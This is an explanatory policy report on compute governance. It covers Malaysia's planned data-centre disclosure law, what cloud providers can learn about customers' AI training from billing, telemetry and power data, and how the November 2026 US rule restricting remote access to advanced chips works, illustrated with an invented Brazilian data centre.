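Malaysia already has the chips but needs to learn where they are and what happens to them. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Applicants would have to disclose a site's operator, its location and the number of GPUs they bring into the country, according to a Reuters report, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would also have to report their electricity use.

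Johari later said the duty would cover only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Malaysia would thus use its territorial authority to collect information about chips that US law restricts.

Malaysia currently requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export high-performance American ones. Johari's main concern is illegal re-export. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relays reports by the news agency Bernama, says he told journalists that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then moved them abroad. When journalists asked about Speedmatrix, he said he could not see which law would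 justify an investigation if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres.

Electricity use offers a rough check on the declared number of chips. Take the typical data centre of 2023, with 16,000 H100s and a capacity of 20 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. If the owner secretly exported a quarter of the chips, full use of the rest would need

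12,000 × 1.25 kW = 15 MW.

But the meter would also show 15 megawatts if all 16,000 chips were present and used an average of 0.94 kilowatts each, perhaps because some were idle. Power data could therefore reveal that a building said to hold thousands of busy GPUs is almost empty, but not that a modest number of chips had been diverted. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes a similar objection and warns that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. Inspectors who compared serial numbers with import records would get a much more reliable count.

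A cluster's chips and electricity use do not show who is using it over the network. A server in Johor uses about the same power for a customer in Kuala Lumpur as for one in Hangzhou. Identifying remote users has become more urgent since a US rule of 19 November began to restrict remote access for some Chinese customers. Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers based in China and would collect customer information under the new requirements.

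That information may be hard to get. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysia could override these agreements by law, but Tan added that colocation companies may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power in their buildings. For those sites, the government would have to question the tenants that own or operate the servers, and some may keep their customer records in another country.

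## What can a compute provider see of its customers' AI work?

The owner of a data centre in Johor may have little idea who uses the chips inside it. The company that rents out those chips knows much more, if only because it has to send its customers a bill. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments draw on this knowledge, much as they rely on banks to keep records of payments and on airlines to check passengers' identities. Their proposal concerns only customers who use enough compute to develop or run the most advanced models. It gives compute providers four roles:

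- As securers, providers protect buildings, servers and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model. Heim and colleagues think the usual measures stop opportunists but not hackers who work for a state.
- As record keepers, they store information on who used how much compute. They already do this for their own purposes.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether the work matches what the customer has declared. Checking the type and size of a job is probably feasible. Checking which data went into a model is not, unless the provider looks at the data.
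- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules. Closing an account is easy, but blocking one particular model is not, because the provider would first have to find out which model is running.

Reporting to a government is a separate step. A provider could keep its records private until it received a warrant, or the law could require it to report all very large training runs.

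### What is in the records?

Heim and colleagues compiled a list of what providers collect from public privacy policies and six interviews with providers. The table summarises it.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider usually have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, with false details |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
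| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| Chip measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| Content | Code, training data, model settings | No | Yes, by encrypting it |

AWS's ordinary records of the Swallow project would have included the team's use of 32 servers with eight H100s each for 16 days, and the amount of data it kept in S3. AWS also hosted the tools that monitored the chips' health. AWS could not have learned from those records that the team was teaching the model Japanese. To find that out, it would have had to open the training files or ask the team.

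The distinction between records and content is mostly contractual. Providers run the machines, but they promise not to look at customers' files unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or a repair requires it. Access also depends on the type of service. On a "bare metal" server the customer installs all the software, so the provider has less access to chip measurements, although it still runs the network.

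### How much computing did a customer use?

Billing records are enough for a rough estimate of the size of a training run:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs the following number of operations in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

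(989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,500 chips, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,250. At $2.95 per chip-hour, the runs would cost roughly $207 million and $21 million.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time exactly, and can look up the peak speed. Utilisation is the uncertain part.

| Utilisation | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | What 32,500 chips perform in 90 days |
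|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,500 | 65,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30% | 4,300 | 43,300 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 3,250 | 32,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 2,600 | 26,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Two runs from earlier sections indicate the likely error. If AWS had assumed 40% utilisation for Swallow, it would have estimated 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% more than the 1.3 × 10²³ given by the 6 × N × D rule, which uses the size of the model and its training data. The same assumption for SmolLM3 gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 60% too high, because its chips averaged only about a quarter of their rated speed. Hugging Face had also planned that run with a peak of 720 teraFLOP per second instead of 989, and a utilisation figure is of little use unless the provider and customer mean the same peak.

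For most customers the uncertainty doesn't matter. Even at full speed, a customer would need 13,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so without measuring anything, a provider can rule out anyone who rents fewer for that long. H100s work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for training, so a cautious provider would set the threshold at 6,500.

For the few customers above such a limit, Heim and colleagues suggest measuring more directly. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips carry out, and memory traffic and power use provide further clues. But a provider that knows the precise total still can't tell whether the customer trained one large model or ten smaller ones. Network records can help, because two groups of chips that never exchange data are not training the same model.

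### Which laws use compute thresholds?

Most laws that count operations place the duty on the developer, not on the company that rents out the chips.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has the duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, on training | 10²⁶ operations in a training run | Developer | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, on clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast networking | Company that owns or builds the cluster | October 2023 to January 2025 |
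| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Developer | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in training | Developer | Since January 2026 |
| US rule on remote access | 12 million TPP of computing capacity | Exporters and foreign data-centre operators | Since 19 November 2026 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold could pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Act uses "provider" to mean the developer, so a cloud operator that only rents out the chips has no such duty.

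Developers may estimate their total from the hardware they used, as in the formula above, or from the model's design. The total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss the limitations of both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service. They see a need for standard methods, especially for models with complicated designs.

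Cloud records could be used to check what developers declare. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days. If the chips did nothing else, they ran at only 6.5% of their peak speed. There may be a good explanation, such as many failed experiments or a large inference service, but the Commission would have reason to ask for it.

The US had begun to build a system of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs and their security measures, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at peak speed. A third of that number could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so owners of many capable clusters would not have had to report them. The order also set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained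 mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Chip-hours could have helped to check how much computing a model used, but not whether its training data was mainly biological.

A Commerce Department proposal from early 2024 would also have required compute providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

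The US rule of November 2026 applies when a foreign data centre gives certain customers, chiefly companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

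A limit on capacity is easy to check against a provider's records. The provider only has to count the chips available to the customer, and doesn't need to know how heavily the customer used them or whether it trained anything on them. The drawback is that the limit also applies to a customer who rents 800 H100s to run a finished chatbot.

### Can a provider tell training from other work?

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips run at a steady pace, exchanging data with one another in regular bursts but little with the internet. A service that answers users' questions has constant outside traffic, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

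Heim and colleagues propose that providers combine these signs with the customer's declaration of its work. The provider would first list the few hardware set-ups powerful enough for a frontier run, then collect examples of different jobs on each. When a customer rented such a set-up, software would compare the declared work with the measurements, and staff would follow up unclear cases.

The best evidence that such software could work comes from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine measurements that the chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software correctly identified whether a run was training in 98.2% of cases, without access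 to the code, the data or the model.

Even at that accuracy, most of the software's alerts could be false if training runs are rare. The software missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs and 20 of them were training runs, the software would probably find all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 980. A provider could tolerate that many false alerts if it asked the customer about each one, but not if it reported each one to the authorities. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust the software to produce fewer false alarms, at the risk of missing more training.

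Customers may also try to disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tested the software on 20 families of disguises, each time leaving the tested family out of its training examples. It averaged 92.2%, but fell below 90% on five families. The hardest to detect combined inference with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The software detected this disguise only 43% of the time, because the brief training steps are difficult to spot among the inference. However, LoRA adapts an existing model, so it would not help someone hide the training of a frontier model from scratch. All the tests used at most eight chips in one server, so nobody knows how well the results apply to a cluster of 30,000.

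### What can a power meter detect?

Another weakness of the chip measurements is that whoever controls the server's software can falsify them. This matters most when the developer owns the server. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. Five seconds of data were enough to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

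Gargiulo and Kulp could detect training mainly because power dips briefly when the optimiser updates the weights. They tried four ways of disguising training, which typically made it much slower. Three of the four rarely evaded a detector trained on the other disguises. The fourth, which used LoRA, sometimes did, until they added a rule that checks specifically for the dip. But they tested a single chip, and an inspector would need access to the inside of the servers to install such probes.

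A meter on the building's power line would be far less intrusive. A training run alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method that sonar operators use to follow a faint, drifting tone. With five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, the adapted method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

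An operator could obscure the regular rhythm of training by varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version of this tactic hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took roughly two to four times as much compute.

The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation. The standard simulation includes nothing between the chips and the meter, such as a battery, that would smooth out the rhythm. Other machines that work in regular cycles could also set off the detector. The electricity reports that Malaysia is considering would need readings several times a second, rather than a monthly total, to be useful for this purpose.

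### What could a provider miss?

A developer might divide its work among several providers to stay below a threshold. Suppose it needs 10²⁶ FLOP and trains for 30 days at each of three companies in turn. Each company would record only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but would see 32,500 chips in use, the same number as if the whole 90-day run took place at one company. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the speed of computing as well as the total.

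That precaution fails if the developer uses all three at the same time, with about 10,800 chips at each. Methods such as DiLoCo have made this more practical. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above today's models. This is convincing for developers at the frontier, but a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only three providers to stay below 10²⁶ at each. The providers could compare records, though competition law may restrict competitors from sharing customer information.

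If a developer owns its chips, as Google and xAI do, no outside provider can keep records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies, but concede that a company has little reason to report itself. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A sealed power meter could help if it worked as well in real buildings as in the simulation. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so they have a milder form of the same conflict of interest when they rent chips to it.

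Encrypted processing limits what even a determined provider can learn. Some chips, including the H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area where the server's operator cannot read the code or data. The provider still knows how many chips the customer has and how much power they use, but it cannot inspect the code or data to settle a doubtful case.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the same technology might eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work, such as which safety test they ran, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

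### What if the computing comes after training?

Compute thresholds are based on the idea that a model's abilities depend mainly on how much computing went into its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is becoming less true. They describe several "non-model gains", which are improvements that don't come from a better base model. Two matter most to cloud operators. An inference gain comes from using more computing for each answer, for example by letting the model reason longer. A systems gain comes from what developers build around the model, such as tools and groups of cooperating copies.

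One example is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters. With a technique that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them, it performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If Alibaba trained it on the full 36 trillion tokens it reports for Qwen3, the 6 × N × D rule gives about 9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The EU AI Act's basic rules for general-purpose models start at around 10²³ FLOP and could apply to this model, but its training compute would be less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, which triggers extra safety duties.

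A provider would notice heavy inference, because the chips would be busy and the customer would pay for them. But it would not know which model was running or what it was being used for, and it may not even know who was using it. A cloud operator that rents servers to Anthropic has Anthropic as its customer, not the people who send prompts to Claude. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system on Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic was in a much better position to detect this than any company that rented it chips.

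Goemans and colleagues argue for keeping rules for models and adding other kinds of oversight, including oversight of cloud deployment. They also accept that extra inference can replace training only within limits. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company trains models and rents out compute, so it has a stake in who gets the new duties.

The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so software that recognises training by its pattern could miss a large part of the work. The EU's rules add to the problem because they count generating synthetic training data towards a model's total compute, while a provider's software would probably classify it as inference. *Hardware-Level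 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and notes that nobody has worked out a full set of rules for inference.

### What did Microsoft's business records reveal?

A 2025 case gives some idea of what a provider can establish without reading its customer's files. In August, the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

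Smith said the review had not accessed the ministry's content. It relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

The records were evidently good enough for Microsoft to act on, but the company did not discover the problem from them. An earlier review, which Microsoft published in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, journalists had sources who knew what the files contained, and Smith acknowledged that this information had helped. Microsoft could not tell from a very large storage bill in the Netherlands what was being stored, since a film archive could have the same bill. Once it had a specific allegation, it could check whether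 the location, quantity and services matched.

The Microsoft case concerned storage and finished AI services rather than model training, but the same reasoning should apply to a secret training run. Billing records could confirm or weaken a tip that a company had trained a large model in a certain month, but they could not establish what the model was for. Microsoft needed only its own terms of service and a reason to look, not a new law or new monitoring equipment.

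### How much should providers report?

Customers have good reasons to object to closer monitoring. Chip-hours can be a trade secret, because a competitor who learns that a laboratory has booked 32,500 chips until March can guess when its next model will appear. The largest providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also compete with many AI developers. A duty to collect more data would give them a better view of their rivals' work, unless the law also restricted how they could use it.

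Governments could misuse the information too. Heim and colleagues point out that US intelligence orders in 2022 covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. Foreign customers might leave a provider that had to report on them.

Even data that contain no customer content can reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and weights. In other studies, researchers recovered users' text by observing which parts of a model handled each word. A probe that takes ten million readings a second may therefore collect more than an inspector needs. Rahman and Tajdari's method, which takes one reading per second, carries much less risk and was about as accurate in their tests, but it requires trust in the server's software.

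Heim and colleagues try to meet these objections by limiting the system. It would cover only customers using compute at the scale of frontier AI, nearly all of them companies, which have fewer privacy rights than individuals under laws such as the GDPR. Governments would receive anonymous totals to inform general policy. Providers would keep the detailed records and release them only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or the law required it. For customers in allied countries, a provider could report to the customer's government instead of the US government.

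The case for narrow reporting is strongest where the developer already has to declare its training compute. If a provider told the same regulator how many chips the developer rented and for how long, the regulator would learn little beyond what it was already entitled to know, and could check a figure it cannot now verify. Automatic reports based on workload classification are harder to defend. Providers would have to constantly measure the workloads of customers who had done nothing suspicious, and at the error rates in Rahman and Tajdari's study, many of the companies reported would not have been training a model.

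## Who can be refused compute, and by what rule?

A cloud provider that knows who its customers are can also refuse to serve them. It usually doesn't need a law to do so, because it can rely on its own terms, a failed credit check or a shortage of chips. Governments have been slower to decide who may rent compute. The most far-reaching attempt so far is probably the American one, which grew out of chip export controls.

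### Chips that a company could rent but not buy

The American export restrictions of 2022 covered advanced AI chips shipped to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, extended them to chips sent to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer have the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. But the text did not mention renting chips, which a customer can do without receiving them. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the American law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, concludes that the older rules restricted sales but arguably still allowed remote access.

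According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China, but renting computing power was simpler and appeared to be legal.

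Egan and Heim had already pointed to this gap in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute. They argued that rented compute is easier to control than sold chips, because a provider can limit the quantity and cut off access at any time. Cutting off access can stop a training run, but it can't recover weights the customer has already downloaded.

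*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which BIS proposed that January, would have applied identity checks to foreign customers of American IaaS providers. BIS had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. The end of Biden's order on AI removed the basis for reporting large training runs, but the identity checks rested on a separate order that President Trump issued in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term.

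Biden's government also tried to control where the chips went through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The rule exempted eighteen allies, capped exports to many other countries, and let a buyer import a small quantity each year without a licence. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

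For the next 18 months, the main official guidance on remote access was a warning from BIS to suppliers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS told them to treat cloud training for Chinese companies as a "red flag", a sign that the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers had to look into the purpose of the work, but a Chinese company could in principle still use the cloud to train an ordinary commercial model.

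### Who needs a licence now?

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the warning with a licence requirement. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), already applies, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own AI chips manufactured abroad.

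The central provision covers exports of advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to foreign data centres. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the list also includes Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Haiti and Lebanon.

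BIS controls what the data centre may receive and leaves it to the data centre to refuse the Chinese customer, which does not apply for anything. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

An operator can also need a licence for chips it already has. If it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within the country, even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's account, notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

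The rule does not, however, cover data centres in the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has not left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents it. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to an American provider with such a customer, but they are not in place.

### Which customers count?

The headquarters test is based on a company's ultimate parent. The Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, while the Beijing office of a German company apparently does not. Customer checks have to go further. BIS expects data centre operators to find out about any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, because a Chinese company might otherwise rent through a nominally independent firm it had set up. The text does not clearly make every company with a Chinese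 shareholder a restricted customer, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that Chinese owners control. A cautious operator will probably follow the wider reading.

A restricted company also cannot avoid the rule by renting through a middleman. The rule covers access "to or for" such a company, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes access by customers who train or provide models for one. The word "provide" could make the rule broad. If a European developer sells access to a finished model to thousands of companies, a few of them Chinese, it is unclear how much of its cluster would count as compute provided for the Chinese ones.

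The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Connecting distant sites is a large part of what hyperscalers sell, so they may have to add up their restricted customers' use across many countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest.

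The definition fits less well when the customer connects the sites. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and uses a method like DiLoCo to train one model on both clusters. The operators share nothing and may not know about each other. It is doubtful that their sites are "linked", and each operator could honestly say it did not know of a larger project.

### How large is the threshold?

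An H100's TPP is 15,832 when calculated from its 8-bit speed and 15,824 when calculated from its 16-bit speed. Using the higher figure, as National Law Review does, a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence. National Law Review also gives the equivalents for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
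| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit of 758 H100s is less than half of that, although it measures access rather than shipments. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new limit is also much lower than that, since 758 H100s need less than 1 megawatt at 1.25 kilowatts per chip.

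A customer can still do useful work below the limit. SmolLM3 was trained on 384 H100s and Swallow's additional training used 256, so a Chinese company could repeat either project abroad without anyone needing a licence. At $2.95 per chip-hour, renting 757 H100s for a year costs about $20 million. But the customer could not train a very large model in a reasonable time. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about 385 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

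A higher limit would have caused less trouble for ordinary businesses, but it would have been easier to avoid. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and stay below the American threshold, a developer would have to spread its 32,500 H100s over 43 unlinked data centres, which would be hard to arrange and harder to keep secret. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take only five data centres. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to training at the frontier, but a much smaller one to a patient company that wants a good model of an earlier generation.

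### What happens to existing customers?

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by that date is not enough. BIS will decide case by case. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

That wording leaves some doubt about what an operator risks by ignoring the deadline. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS also does not define the "significant" computing power that makes one necessary, though it presumably means 12 million TPP. The threat to future supplies may be enough to make an operator comply if it plans to buy newer chips, but one that is content with its existing chips has more reason to wait.

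BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems". These choose which products, videos or advertisements to show a user, and Chinese shopping and social media companies run them for customers worldwide. The software may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, so a system that also generates text or images does not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

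The exception covers companies that are unlikely to train a frontier model on their rented chips, but it is difficult to enforce. The same accelerators can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. A provider that sees only billing records would notice no change. It could ask to measure the workload, but recommender systems also need training, so detecting that a cluster is training something would not show whether the customer still qualifies for the exception.

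### One data centre, four customers

Suppose Ipê Compute, an invented Brazilian company, wants to buy 200 B200s for its data centre in São Paulo and rent all of them to a Brazilian bank. The server maker asks for records of Ipê's customer checks, because the rule covers any new chips for a data centre that exceeds the threshold, whoever will use them.

Ipê already rents H100s to four customers. For each one, it has to find out who signed the contract, who benefits from the work and where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists these among the main questions an operator should ask.

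| Customer | H100s | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian bank | 900 | No |
| Games studio in São Paulo with a parent company in Shenzhen | 300 | Yes |
| Irish consultancy training a model for a client in Shanghai | 350 | Yes, because the work is for the client |
| Online shop with a parent company in Hangzhou, for product recommendations only | 400 | No, if BIS receives the required report |

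The studio and the consultancy have 650 H100s between them, or 10.3 million TPP. The text appears to count restricted companies together, although some law firms describe the threshold as if it applied to each company separately. If the companies are counted together, Ipê is still below the limit.

This count left out Ipê's second site, in Chile, where the games studio rents another 150 H100s. The two sites share storage and move jobs between them, so they are probably linked. Including the Chilean site raises the total to 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, so the server maker now needs a licence to deliver the bank's B200s. Ipê can avoid this requirement by taking 43 H100s away from the studio or the consultancy.

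The consultancy could cause more trouble than the studio. If it refused to say who the model was for because it had promised its client confidentiality, Ipê could not give the server maker enough information. Under the rule, that is a red flag, and BIS would presume that the server maker knew of a prohibited use unless the server maker resolved the doubt before delivery. The simplest way for Ipê to keep its supplier would be to drop the consultancy, even if the secret client was in Dublin. Companies with complicated ownership or secretive clients may therefore lose access to compute that the rule allows them to have.

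Ipê would also have to notice if the use of the chips changed after they arrived. If the online shop starts to write product descriptions with a language model on its 400 H100s, the exception no longer applies, and the restricted companies would then have almost 1,200 chips. According to an earlier National Law Review article, suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn the recipient in advance that such a change needs BIS's permission.

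### Five countries with an extra licence

Because Ipê is a Brazilian company in Brazil, its supplier needs a licence even if none of its customers is Chinese. BIS now requires one for advanced AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it considers the risk of illegal re-export higher than normal. Licences for these countries depend partly on how good their export controls are and how well they cooperate with BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where shipments also need a licence unless every company involved is pre-approved.

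Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this licence for the five countries. Their suppliers only have to send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. If AWS ordered the same 200 B200s for its São Paulo region, its supplier could deliver them and report the sale the following month, while Ipê would have to wait for BIS to consider its case.

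Such a delay hurts a small provider during a shortage, since a customer who needs accelerators soon has a reason to choose AWS instead. The security argument for treating the companies differently is that the US can punish an American parent more easily than a Brazilian one. But the measure will probably strengthen the hyperscalers in countries where local providers were trying to compete with them. The exemption covers only deliveries, so AWS would still need permission to rent more than 757 H100s in São Paulo to Chinese companies.

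BIS also put pressure on governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklisting. It can also add countries to the list of five. This pressure gives Malaysia a strong reason to collect information about its data centres, whatever it thinks of the American rule.

On paper, Chinese companies now have a better chance of renting Nvidia's newer chips than of buying them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) eased its licence policy for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200. It now reviews applications that meet certain conditions case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The B200 is too powerful to qualify, but a data centre in Thailand that wants to rent B200s to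 a Chinese company gets a case-by-case review under the new rule on renting. BIS's decisions may turn out differently in practice.

### Did BIS already have this power?

For years BIS told companies that cloud computing services were not themselves subject to export controls. In January 2009 it advised that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

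The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. The rule's text calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

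The argument is partly persuasive, because BIS could already forbid the owner of an American machine abroad to resell it or use it for certain purposes. The new rule formally regulates the chips and their owners, and a ban on delivering chips to a data centre with certain customers looks much like other controls on use. BIS's case is weaker when it treats the arrival of a new tenant as a "transfer" of chips that stay in the same rack and belong to the same owner. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the rule, authorises the whole rule.

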